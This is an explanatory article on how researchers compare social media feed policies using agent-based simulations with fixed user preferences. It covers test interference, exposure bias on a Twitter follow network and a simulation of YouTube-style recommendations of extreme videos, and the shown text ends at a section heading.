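# Comparing social media feed algorithms in simulation with users whose preferences stay fixed

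## Why feeds are compared in simulation, and what fixed preferences mean

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening the app. A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so it needs a rule, called the feed policy, to decide which posts each user sees and in what order. The oldest and simplest policy is newest-first, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, starting with the most recent. Platforms now typically rank posts with a recommender, a program that predicts which posts each user will react to.

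Swapping one policy for another greatly changes exposure, meaning what users see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that participants would have seen on X (formerly Twitter) under each of its two feeds. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the newest-first feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed.

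Predicting how a policy change would affect a whole platform is harder. One method is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow stated rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern that results. The researcher fills a model platform with simulated users, runs it under one feed policy, then runs it again with the same users under another. In the simplest version, the users' preferences never change.

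### Why a live test is hard to run, and harder to read

The obvious alternative to simulation is a live experiment, or A/B test, in which a working platform randomly assigns real users to different versions. Companies run these tests all the time, but outsiders mostly can't. Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, point out that academics often have no access to deployed systems, and that field experiments long enough to catch slow effects may be prohibitively expensive. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs without X's cooperation, but only because X let users choose between two feeds in 2023. They paid participants to stay on an assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished, but the researchers could not verify that most of them had complied. They could test only the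 two feeds X offered, and X could have changed its algorithm partway through without telling them.

Companies that can run live experiments also face limits. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), written from the travel site Booking.com, says that a company can run only a few live experiments at once, that each may be costly, and that the results may not hold once conditions change. Testing a bad feed live also exposes real people to it. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a software toolkit for simulating recommenders, lists avoiding this ethical problem among the advantages of simulation.

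Even a company with full access and plenty of money runs into interference, which means that users in different test groups affect one another. Suppose a platform moves a few users to a newest-first feed while their friends stay on the algorithmic feed. When the friends share posts they found there, those posts also reach the newest-first users, so the algorithm still shapes what they see (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*).

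A small model shows how much this can hide. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, write user i's outcome, engagement for instance, as

Y_i = α + βZ_i + γρ_i + ε_i

Here α is a baseline, Z_i is 1 if user i has the new feed and 0 if not, ρ_i is the fraction of i's connections who have it, and ε_i is noise. β is the direct effect of the new feed, and γ is the spillover from other people having it. Switching everybody takes both Z_i and ρ_i from 0 to 1, so the full effect is β + γ. But in a test that assigns individuals at random, users with and without the new feed have, on average, nearly the same fraction of connections who have it. The spillover therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the test measures roughly β. If β is 2 and γ is 1, the test measures an effect of about 2, although the full switch would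 have an effect of 3. A bigger test group doesn't help, because the spillover still reaches both groups equally whether 10% or 50% of users have the new feed.

Pouget-Abadie and colleagues looked for the effect in a test of feed ranking on LinkedIn in August 2016. They divided users into 3,000 clusters of connected people. One part of the experiment randomised individuals, and the other randomised whole clusters, which keeps more of a user's connections on the same feed. Without interference, the two estimates should agree. They did not differ significantly before the launch (p = 0.68), but they did two months afterwards (p = 0.048), though only just within the usual threshold of 0.05. However, only 28% of connections were within a cluster, so the design could detect only part of any spillover.

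Users can also interfere with one another without being connected, because a recommender usually learns from everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which users in the control group, whose algorithm had not changed, also began to consume more recently published content. The amount of interference depends on the set-up. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives reasons to expect limited interference in its field experiment on a video platform: only 10% of users received the treatment, and the platform updated its models in batches.

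But keeping the test group small has a drawback. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), both at the games platform Roblox, argue that a small test evaluates the new policy under conditions shaped by the old one. Creators have not adapted to the new policy, the posts it favours reach too few people to become popular, and its training data come mostly from the old system. In one of their cases, a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before each of two launches, but a positive effect after both. They suggest that creators had reworked their thumbnails in the meantime and that the recommender had learned from the results of its own recommendations.

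Bak-Coleman and colleagues list simulation among the remedies for these problems, along with experiments that randomise whole sections of a network. In a simulation, the researcher can switch every user's feed algorithm at once, then rerun the simulation from the same starting point without the switch.

### What a simulated platform consists of

The model needs users, a follow network that records who follows whom, a pool of posts, a feed policy, a behaviour rule and a clock. The behaviour rule is the formula that turns a user's preferences and feed into actions such as liking, sharing or leaving. The clock divides the run into steps.

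In an example step, some users publish posts, which join the pool. For each user, the feed policy then gathers candidate posts, such as everything the accounts she follows have posted or shared, and puts ten of them in her feed. A newest-first policy sorts the candidates by time, while a recommender scores each one by how likely she seems to react. Next, the behaviour rule gives the probability that she likes or shares each post in her feed, and the computer draws random numbers to determine what she does. Anything she shares becomes a candidate for her followers' feeds in the next step. Finally, the program logs the actions, updates the recommender if it learns, takes measurements and advances the clock.

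Studies set up these parts differently. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), 1,000 simulated users post, read, comment, share and react on YSocial, a simulator of platforms like X and Mastodon. The recommender fills a feed with its top-ranked posts, and the user picks one at random to interact with. YSocial can run its users on a language model, but the researchers switched that off so that variation in the generated content would not make the recommender's effect harder to measure.

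### The fixed-preference assumption

Write θ_i for the numbers that describe user i's tastes, such as the chance of liking a post on each topic. Preferences are fixed if

θ_i(t, π) = θ_i for every time step t and every feed policy π

and the user acts with probability P(action | post shown, θ_i). Neither the clock nor the policy appears in that probability. A given post has the same chance of a like from user i on day 1 and on day 100, whichever feed it arrived in.

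When preferences are fixed, a user's tastes stay the same but her behaviour can change. For example, a user might like 30% of the posts she sees on her favourite topic and 10% of all others. A ten-post feed with 3 posts on that topic yields 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.6 likes on average, and one with 7 yields 7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. Her likes go up by half, and the favourite topic's share of them rises from 56% to 88%. Someone looking only at her likes might conclude that her interests had narrowed, even though only the feed changed.

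Now consider a whole run. Its outcome Y, whatever the researcher chooses to measure, is a function of the policy π, everyone's preferences θ, the starting network G, the starting posts C and the random draws s:

Y = F(π, θ, G, C, s)

The simulation runs once under π_1 and again under π_0 with all other inputs the same, so any difference between the results comes from the policy. This includes effects the policy sets off inside the model, such as extra sharing or a recommender learning from reactions to its own suggestions. No live experiment can make this comparison, because nobody can observe the same user on both feeds over the same weeks.

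If preferences could change, the policy would still cause the gap, but the gap would combine the effect of showing the same people different posts with the effect of their preferences changing. Fixing preferences leaves only the first effect. It also rules out by assumption the kind of shift in political opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found among users who moved to X's algorithmic feed. Work of this kind keeps its users simple on purpose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) simulates users who behave less realistically than language-model users would, so that one parameter can be varied while the rest stay fixed. None of this makes F resemble a real platform. In a blog post, *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, the T-RECS developers Lucherini, Sun and colleagues call any such result "a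 statement about a model and not a real platform".

### Why one run is not enough

The random draws come from a number generator whose starting value is called the seed. Reusing a seed reproduces a run exactly, while a new seed gives the same users a different history. In the toy example, the number of likes from a single feed has a standard deviation of a little over 1, which is more than the average difference of 0.8 likes between the two kinds of feed. Comparing just one feed of each kind could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order. With 1,000 independent feeds of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.05.

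Adding users or steps removes that sort of noise, but not the effect of feedback, which can amplify an early accident until it decides the whole run. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) shows this with a market of two products, white and black. Without a recommender, consumers choose white 70% of the time. With a recommender that always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and consumers who take its advice half the time, white's share settles at 0.85 in about 73% of runs and at 0.35 in the other 27%, even though the tastes and rules are identical in every run. A researcher who ran the model once, for however long, would see one of these outcomes and have no hint of the other.

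Researchers repeat each comparison over many random seeds and report the average and the spread. Using the same seeds for both policies helps, but a gap between two runs can still be due to chance, because the same random number may apply to a different post once the feeds diverge.

### Counting concentration, from 2009 to T-RECS

Fleder and Hosanagar asked whether recommenders spread sales over more products or concentrate them on a few hits. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every product sells equally, towards 1, when one product gets all the sales. Studies of feeds apply it to attention. For example, if four posts get 10, 20, 30 and 40 views, the least-viewed quarter of posts has 10% of the views, the bottom half has 30% and the bottom three quarters have 60%. When these running totals are plotted against the share of posts, the area under the line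 is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for perfect equality. The Gini coefficient is the difference divided by 0.5, so 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. Four posts with 25 views each score 0. If one post has all 100 views, the score is 0.75, which is the maximum for four posts. The maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of posts grows.

The recommenders they tested used collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar past reactions liked. The basic version finds the consumers whose purchase counts are most similar to a given consumer's and recommends whatever that group has bought most. It uses no information about the products themselves, and it cannot recommend a product that nobody has bought yet, however well it would suit someone.

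In the simulation, 50 consumers and 50 products sit at points on a two-dimensional map of tastes, and consumers are more likely to buy products near them. A recommendation makes the consumer permanently aware of a product and gives it a temporary boost, but the points never move. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini coefficient of sales rose from 0.72 without recommendations to 0.81 with the basic filter. With a variant that gives less weight to products popular with everybody, the average was 0.74, and the coefficient rose in 83% of runs. Under that variant, the average consumer knew of more products than without recommendations and bought a wider range of them, but the filter had largely introduced consumers to the same products.

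The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the researchers' choices. Without the temporary boost, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4%, and the variant lowered it by the same amount. The effect also depends on what the filters are compared with. A simple list of the five best-sellers raised the coefficient to 0.85, so in a market that already had such a list, either filter would make sales less concentrated.

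Many simulations followed. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 of them for the T-RECS paper and found that 12 research teams had written their own software, which makes it hard to tell whether two studies disagree because of their assumptions or their code. T-RECS is a Python software package that supplies ready-made users, items, content creators, recommenders and measurements. It stores a user's actual preferences separately from the recommender's estimate of them, so the estimate can improve or get worse while those preferences stay fixed. Researchers can also let the actual preferences change over time.

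As a test, the team rebuilt an earlier simulation of how recommenders make users' behaviour more alike. They ran 400 trials for each recommender, using the same users and items for every recommender within a trial. As in the original, users became more alike when the recommender kept retraining on their reactions than when it trained only once. The exact figures did not match the original ones. The team had worked only from the published description and had not asked for the original code.

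## Five feeds on a Twitter network of 173,000 accounts

People judge how common an opinion or habit is partly by how often they see it, and on social media the feed determines what they see. In *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024) tested how much different feed policies distort that impression. They placed users with fixed preferences on a Twitter follow network, gave some of them a trait, and compared five feeds. Their main measure was exposure bias, or how common the trait looks in users' feeds minus how common it is in the whole network.

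Some of this gap can exist before any ranking takes place, because the accounts people follow are not a random sample of accounts.

### How a follow network skews what its users see

Suppose a college has one class of 90 students and nine classes of 10. The average class has 18 students, but half of the students are in the class of 90, so the average student's class has 50. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (Lerman, 2024) uses class sizes to explain the friendship paradox: your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. Popular people appear on many friend lists, so they raise the average for everyone who knows them.

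The same thing happens with followers. If accounts have d̄ followers on average, with variance Var(d), then choosing a follow link at random and looking at the account it leads to gives an average of

d̄ + Var(d) / d̄

followers. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, measured this among 5,599 Twitter users in 2014. The average user had about 124 followers within the group, while the average followed account had 367.

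A trait looks more common than it is when the people who have it are more popular than the rest. Researchers measure this with the correlation between having the trait and having followers:

ρ = P(x=1) / (σ_x σ_k) × (⟨k⟩_{x=1} − ⟨k⟩)

Here x is 1 for users with the trait and 0 for the others, P(x=1) is the share of users who have it, and k is a user's number of followers. ⟨k⟩_{x=1} is the average number of followers among users with the trait, ⟨k⟩ is the average for everyone, and the σs are standard deviations. If the two averages are equal, ρ is 0. If 5% of the 5,599 users had some trait and averaged 350 followers, compared with 124 for everyone, ρ would be about 0.3, and 0.05 × 350 / 124 = 14% of follow links would lead to a user with the trait.

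The distortion can be much larger for some people than for others. In *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) drew the same 14-person network twice and gave three people the trait each time. In one drawing, all 11 of the others have the trait in at least half of their neighbours, an effect they named the majority illusion. In the other, none of them does. They also generated networks of 10,000 people with a few very large hubs, where 60% to 80% of people could see a majority with the trait when only 5% had it. The illusion grew with ρ, with the size of the hubs, and with the tendency of popular people to connect to unpopular ones.

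Bartley and colleagues took their bias formula from Alipourfard and colleagues. Let q(v) be the share of the accounts user v follows that have the trait. Then

B_local = (average of q(v) over all users) − P(x=1)

and they call this the local bias. If 5% of users have the trait but follow lists contain 20% trait-holders on average, the local bias is +0.15. A negative value means that the trait looks rarer than it is. Each user counts once, whether she follows ten accounts or ten thousand. A trait-holder therefore adds more to the bias if her followers follow hardly anyone else, since she then makes up a large part of what they see.

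Alipourfard and colleagues applied the formula to hashtags, treating "used this hashtag" as the trait. About 3.1% of users had posted #ferguson, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had posted it. Of the 1,153 most popular hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were, while some, such as #oscars, looked rarer.

All of that comes from the follow network alone. The feed shows only some of the available posts, so Bartley and Lerman (2024), in *RTs ≠ Endorsements*, distinguish the people a user follows, the people who are active, and the people the feed shows her. In the simulation, Bartley and colleagues kept the local bias formula but replaced the follow list with the accounts the feed had shown.

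### The simulated platform

Alipourfard and colleagues collected the follow network. They started with 100 Twitter users who discussed ballot initiatives during California's 2012 election, and added accounts those users followed until they had 5,599 people. They then recorded everyone these people followed. Bartley and colleagues thinned the result to about 173,000 users and 1.5 million follow links to reduce running time. The source data covers over 600,000 users from June to November 2014 according to the original paper, but 4 million users from May to September according to the simulation paper.

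The measurements cover only the feeds and likes of the 5,599 core users. The other accounts mainly supply posts. Since the original data contain only the core users' follow lists, a celebrity with millions of followers on Twitter has at most 5,599 in this network. If all 1.5 million links start from core users, each core user follows about 268 accounts on average.

Before a run begins, the computer gives each user the trait at random, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 50%. The trait can stand for a demographic group or an opinion. The run then goes through 36 steps of one hour each. In each step:

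1. Each user logs on with probability 0.083, which comes to about two sessions a day. Bartley and colleagues chose this figure to fit X's statement that users spend an average of 32 minutes a day on the platform.
2. A user who has logged on publishes some posts. The program draws the number from a skewed distribution with a median of one and an average of about 1.6.
3. She receives a feed of 30, 50 or 100 posts, depending on the run. The candidates come from accounts she follows and from accounts that those accounts follow.
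4. She likes each post with probability 0.20 if its author matches her on the trait, meaning that both have it or both lack it. Otherwise the probability is 0.05.

The last step, the behaviour rule, contains all of a user's preferences. The only feature of a post that affects the user's behaviour is its author's trait, so its content makes no difference. Bartley and colleagues picked the values 0.20 and 0.05 so that an active user would probably like at least one post per session, and did not take them from data.

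After 24 steps, the program erases its record of which accounts each user has seen. This imitates the loss of the network's data from the previous day and checks that the measurements settle back to similar values. The average core user logs on three times over the whole run.

### Five ways to choose the posts

In any one run, every user gets the same feed policy. The random feed shuffles the candidate posts and shows the first 30 (or 50, or 100). The newest-first feed sorts them by time.

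Two of the feeds come from trained recommenders. Neural collaborative filtering gives each user and each post a list of numbers, and trains a neural network to predict from the two lists whether that user will like that post. Wide & Deep, a design by researchers at Google, combines a simple model that memorises particular combinations of features with a neural network that generalises to new ones. Both recommenders retrain at every step on the core users' likes. Bartley and colleagues used basic versions of both. They could not directly use the recommender code that X had published, because it relied on other models and running services.

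The fifth feed, MinimizeRho, is a greedy rule invented for the paper, meaning that it picks whatever helps most right now without planning ahead. It ignores what users like and ranks posts by how much showing each one would reduce the difference ⟨k⟩_{x=1} − ⟨k⟩ in the formula for ρ. The paper describes the rule only briefly, but it appears to work on the network of links that users have been shown, where k is the number of users who have seen an account. If trait-holders have so far reached fewer users than the average account, showing one of their posts narrows the difference, so the rule moves those posts up. If they have reached more, it moves other people's posts up.

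### What the likes teach a recommender

The like probabilities have a consequence that is easy to miss. Take a 30-post feed that mirrors a network where 5% of users have the trait. On average it holds 1.5 posts by trait-holders and 28.5 by others. The expected number of likes is then

- for a user without the trait: 28.5 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.05 ≈ 5.8
- for a user with the trait: 1.5 × 0.20 + 28.5 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7

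Users without the trait are also 19 times as numerous, so they give more than 98% of all likes. Posts by trait-holders make up 5% of the feeds but receive only 1.5% of the likes. A recommender trained on this record learns mostly from the majority. If it learns only which authors tend to get likes, it will show trait-holders less often than their numbers warrant. At 15% prevalence, trait-holders give 2.2 likes each and other users give 5.3. At 50%, both groups give 3.75 and their posts do equally well, so the likes no longer lead the recommender to underrepresent trait-holders.

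A better recommender would learn what each user likes and show trait-holders more posts by other trait-holders, but this would gain little when the trait is rare. At 5% prevalence, the average user already likes 5.6 posts out of 30, and perfect matching for everyone would raise that only to 6, a gain of about 8%. At 50% prevalence, perfect matching would raise likes from 3.75 to 6, a gain of 60%.

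### What Bartley and colleagues found

The paper presents its results mainly as graphs, with few numbers. The random feed and the greedy rule had the local bias closest to zero throughout. The two trained feeds behaved much like each other and had negative local bias, so users saw fewer trait-holders than there were, as the arithmetic suggests. Negative values need careful reading because at 5% prevalence even a feed that hid every trait-holder would score only −0.05.

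The Gini coefficient measured how unequally users' attention fell on the accounts they saw. It was lowest for the random and newest-first feeds and tended to be highest for the trained ones, which kept showing a narrower set of accounts. Under the greedy rule, it started low and rose over the run until it was close to its level for the newest-first and trained feeds, and it rose the same way after the reset. With 100-post feeds, it ended up closer to the level for the trained feeds. Still, users saw more different accounts under the greedy rule than under any other policy except the random feed.

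Core users liked about the same number of posts whichever feed they had. Bartley and colleagues reasonably take this as a check that the differences in exposure do not come from differences in behaviour. It also means that the trained recommenders did little to help users find more posts they liked. At 5% prevalence they could hardly have done more, for the reason above. At 50% they had plenty of room to improve, but the feeds no longer differed in precision, the share of the top posts in a feed that the user likes. Neural collaborative filtering was among the more precise feeds at 5% but lost that advantage at 50%.

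This pattern fits a recommender that had learned which authors were generally liked, and little else. One that had learned individual tastes should show the opposite pattern. Such limited learning would not be surprising after 36 hours of data and about three sessions per user, especially since most posts are new and few people have had the chance to like them. The negative bias may therefore be specific to recommenders that have barely started to learn, and a well-trained one could behave differently on the same network.

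### Problems with the comparison

The biggest limitation is that the trait is assigned at random, which leaves the greedy rule little to correct. Because the assignment ignores popularity, trait-holders have about as many followers as everyone else, and ρ starts close to zero. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of random networks. If people get their opinions at random, the probability that most of them are under a majority illusion goes to 0 as the network grows, but it can go to 1 if opinions depend on how many connections people have, at least in networks with large hubs.

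In the simulation, a feed that ignores both traits and likes, as the random and newest-first feeds do, has an expected local bias of zero. The greedy rule could at best match them, so the fact that it matched the random feed is weak evidence of what it would do on a real platform. The two feeds might differ for a trait like #ferguson, which was about four times as common on people's follow lists as in the network. A random feed drawn from those lists would pass the distortion on, while the greedy rule might remove it. Bartley and colleagues mention running versions with different values of ρ, but they do not report the local bias figures that would show whether the two feeds differ.

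The greedy rule needs every user's trait as an input. The simulation assigns these traits, so it can easily supply them, but a real platform would have to ask its users for their politics or ethnicity, or guess. Someone must also decide in advance which trait matters, and balancing one trait does nothing for the others. The rule scores well partly because it aims at something very close to the measure that Bartley and colleagues use to evaluate it.

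Local bias is an average, so it can also hide differences between groups of users. For example, a feed could show trait-holders only one another and show everyone else only people without the trait. At 5% prevalence, the average of q(v) would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so the local bias would be zero even though the feed had completely separated the two groups. Bartley and Lerman warn in their position paper that exposure can look fair in aggregate while some groups of users have very different experiences. The simulation paper leaves subgroup analysis to future work.

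The precision graphs are also hard to use because precision rises over time under every feed, including the random one, which learns nothing. With fixed like probabilities, a random feed at 5% prevalence should stay at about 19% liked posts. Bartley and colleagues point out that they store likes cumulatively, so they would expect the number to grow. A rising line is therefore no evidence that a recommender is improving, and only the gaps between the feeds are informative.

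Chance may explain some of the differences between feeds. Five feeds, three prevalences and three feed lengths make 45 combinations, and the paper mentions no repeated runs or error bars for any of them. Assigning the trait at random still leaves some correlation. Among 5,599 users with the follower counts that Alipourfard and colleagues report, ρ would typically differ from zero by about 0.013, enough to move the share of follow links leading to trait-holders from 5% to 4.6% or 5.4%. Bartley and colleagues suggest that the particular assignment of the trait may explain one result, a drop in the greedy rule's performance with 50-post feeds at 15% prevalence. Small gaps, such as any between the random and newest-first feeds on local bias, could easily be noise. The negative bias of the trained feeds is more credible because two different recommenders showed it and the like probabilities explain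 how it arises.

Bartley and colleagues' conclusion that deep-learning methods "tend to minimize perception bias" does not quite fit these results. The trained feeds had the lowest values, but only because negative values such as −0.04 count as lower than 0. Elsewhere the paper compares feeds by their distance from zero, and by that measure the trained feeds did worse than the random feed and the greedy rule.

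### The same question with archived posts and automated accounts

The group has also studied exposure bias using real posts instead of simulated ones. In a re-ranking study, researchers sort published posts in several ways and compare what users would have seen at the top. The posts reflect real posting habits, but they stay the same however they are ranked, so researchers cannot see how a recommender's choices would affect what happens next.

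In *Evaluating content exposure bias in social networks*, Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2023) found significantly less exposure bias in feeds sorted by popularity than in newest-first feeds. Their 2024 paper, *Impacts of Personalization on Social Network Exposure*, used archived posts from X to compare random order with sorting by recency, popularity and predicted engagement. Simpler algorithmic feeds produced significantly more bias than newest-first, popularity and deep-learning feeds. A 2024 book chapter, *Measuring the Echo-Chamber Phenomenon Through Exposure Bias*, reports that personalised feeds from various types of recommender produced more bias than newest-first and popularity feeds.

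| Study | Less exposure bias | More exposure bias |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2024 | Random, greedy rule | Neural collaborative filtering, Wide & Deep (both negative) |
| *Evaluating content exposure bias*, 2023 | Popularity | Newest-first |
| *Impacts of Personalization*, 2024 | Newest-first, popularity, deep learning | Simpler algorithmic feeds |
| *Measuring the Echo-Chamber Phenomenon*, 2024 | Newest-first, popularity | Personalised feeds of several types |

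Both 2024 studies in the lower rows found that some personalised feeds distort more than newest-first does. The deep learning feed is among the less biased feeds in *Impacts of Personalization* but is furthest from zero in the simulation, probably because the recommenders learned from different data. In the simulation the trait determines the likes, so any recommender that predicts likes will end up sorting authors by trait. Real users like posts for many other reasons, so a recommender trained on their reactions may learn little about the trait.

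A newest-first feed also works differently in the simulation than on real Twitter. Simulated users all log on at the same rate, and the program draws the number of posts afresh each time, so no one consistently posts more than others. A core user follows 268 accounts and has around 37 new posts an hour to choose from. A 30-post newest-first feed therefore reaches back less than an hour and shows a nearly random handful of those accounts. On real Twitter, people who post all day fill a newest-first feed, and the feed is biased if they differ from other users in the trait. *Impacts of Personalization* identifies the correlation between trait and followers after ranking and the length of a session as the two factors that control the bias. The simulation held that correlation near zero at the start.

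Before this work, the group had tested Twitter itself. *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that researchers control. According to Bartley's web page of the same title, eight accounts logged on at about the same time each day for around three weeks and scrolled through about 30 tweets. Four used Twitter's personalised timeline and four used the newest-first one. The personalised timeline showed older tweets and tweets that went on to collect more likes. It also spread exposure to friends' tweets more unequally.

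That last finding matches the simulation, where the trained feeds also tended to have the highest Gini coefficients. It is the closest the simulation has to outside support, but it comes from only eight accounts, and Twitter's recommender was far more complex than the two in the model. However, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of Twitter with real users, cites earlier work with automated accounts in which the algorithmic timeline increased the diversity of sources. Both findings can be true, since a feed can show posts from more accounts and still give most of its space to a few of them.

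The group later ran a larger audit that closely resembles the simulation's 50% condition, but with real posts and Twitter's own recommender. About 30 automated accounts followed the same set of users, half labelled pro-science and half anti-science, for ten months in 2021 and 2022. Some of the accounts favoured one side when they liked tweets and others liked at random, and the researchers split each type between the personalised and newest-first timelines. As in the simulation, the researchers fixed the accounts' preferences in advance, and *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* cautions that results from such accounts may not hold for real people.

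## Extreme videos and the difference between following and choosing

Several audits of YouTube gave automated accounts the simplest instruction, to play whatever the recommender suggested. People are more selective about what they watch. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to argue that this difference could explain a contradiction in the research on extreme videos.

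### The contradiction

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts on political videos, then had them follow the "up next" suggestion up to 20 times. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied 1.2% of recommendations after one step and 2.5% after ten. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues were responding to an earlier version of this audit and to similar ones.

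Evidence for the other side comes from records of what people watched. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) analysed the browsing of 309,813 Americans and found that viewing of far-right videos did not rise during a session. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that logged the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. About half of all views of extremist channels, and of the milder "alternative" ones, came straight after a page outside YouTube. Only 3% of participants ever followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while subscribed to no channels of that type.

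The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The audit's figure peaked at only one recommendation in 40. Chen and colleagues report that in the 2020 study, another YouTube video came immediately before 36–39% of views of alternative and extreme videos, so recommendations may well have played some part. They also collected their data after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce such content, and they call their count of these events a lower bound.

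### The model

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulate 600 users, numbered from the most left-leaning (1) to the most right-leaning (600), and 600 items in five political topics. Each user assigns each item a utility, a fixed number for how much she wants it. The utility of item j to user i is

m_ij = γ_j × C(600, i) × B(i + α_j, 600 − i + β_j) / B(α_j, β_j)

Here C(600, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from 600, and B is the beta function. The formula gives a curve across the line of users. α and β set where the curve peaks and how narrow it is, and γ sets the area under it. All items in a topic share the same curve.

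The model compares what users consume with their relative utility for each topic. A topic's relative utility is the share of a user's choices it would get if the user picked from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's parameters.

| Topic | Items | α | β | γ | Relative utility, user 300 | Relative utility, user 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
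| Far Left | 75 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| Left | 125 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 11% | 0% |
| Center | 200 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 79% | 4% |
| Right | 125 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 11% | 38% |
| Far Right | 75 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 59% |

Far Right items are the favourite kind for only about 50 of the 600 users, and a centrist would pick one about once in 10,000 choices.

The recommender is a collaborative filter much like the basic one that Fleder and Hosanagar tested, but its table records only whether a user has consumed an item (1) or not (0). To score an item for a user, it

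1. measures how similar her row is to everyone else's, using cosine similarity (for two users who have each consumed 60 items and share 15 of them, this is 15/60 = 0.25);
2. takes the ten most similar users, her neighbours;
3. computes the share of those neighbours who have consumed the item, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

In each round it offers her 20 items she has not yet consumed, and she picks one. The number of rounds varies between users and averages 60.

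The simulation first fills the table in a burn-in phase. All 600 users go through their rounds, picking from their lists with probability proportional to utility. In the measurement phase, the simulation temporarily erases a random user's row, puts a single item in it and lets her start again as a newcomer.

### What happened under each rule

In the first simulation, the newcomer follows blindly, picking from the 20 items at random, so only her history, not her tastes, affects what she is shown. Whatever her first item was, the recommender showed her more and more Far Left and Far Right items. For users whose first item was Far Right, that topic made up about 13% of recommendations at step 1 and about 17% at step 20. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share of recommendations began roughly where a random draw would put it and ended about a third higher.

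In the second simulation, the newcomer starts with an item from her favourite topic and picks items in proportion to their utility. The paper plots the results but gives no numbers in the text. Users who started in the Center rarely saw or chose anything from either extreme. Users who started on the Far Right did not see or choose substantially more Far Right items than in the first simulation. Users from every starting point chose extreme items no more often than their relative utility would predict, and on average they chose them less often, so by the paper's definition the recommender was "deamplifying" extreme content.

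Both simulations used the same recommender formula and burn-in, yet the audit-style test and the more realistic one led to opposite conclusions about the algorithm. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the starting item and the measure also differed. The first simulation tests for a rise over time, while the second compares choices with relative utility.

The behaviour rule alone can make a recommender appear to amplify extremism when an audit uses the second yardstick. Even if the recommender only shuffled the catalogue, blind followers would consume 12.5% Far Right items, while users picking by utility from the whole catalogue would choose them only about 6% of the time on average.

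### Why choosing changes the recommendations

The paper does not trace the drift under blind following step by step, but its parameters suggest one cause. If users chose 60 items from the whole catalogue, one near the right-hand end would pick about 28 of the 75 Far Right items (37%), while a centrist would pick about 47 of the 200 Center items (24%). Users who prefer a small topic therefore end up with more items in common.

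Suppose a blind follower has a mixed history, and her neighbours are five far-right users and five centrists, all equally similar to her. A typical Far Right item scores about 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.19. A typical Center item, which the far-right users occasionally choose too, scores about 0.14. Far Right items therefore tend to rank higher on her list, and when she picks at random she adds more of them to her history.

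A centrist who chooses by utility never gets that far. If she is offered one Center item and one Far Right item, she is about 3,000 times as likely to choose the Center item. Her history fills with Center items, so her neighbours are other centrists, who have rarely chosen Far Right items. Those items therefore score close to zero and drop off her list.

Given the whole catalogue, people who like Far Right items would make over 40% of their choices from that topic, but the recommender offers them far less of it. This is probably because they also like Right items, which are more common and have a wider audience, so their neighbours include many people who seldom choose Far Right items. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that such users turn to subscriptions and other websites instead, as the browsing records indicate, but this is conjecture because the model includes neither.

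None of this depends on politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same thing could happen to videos about Japanese carpentry. So the model also leaves out anything that might make extreme videos unusually gripping. The researchers tried only one set of parameters and compare the model to an existence proof, because it shows that one simple mechanism can produce both findings, not that YouTube works this way.

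Some evidence from outside the model supports the mechanism. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares the share of works with content warnings in users' histories with the share in their recommendations. A personalised recommender suggested a smaller share of such works than the histories contained, while a list of popular titles amplified warnings for blood and gore the most. But the comparison covered a single round of recommendations, with no users reacting to them.

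### How people pick

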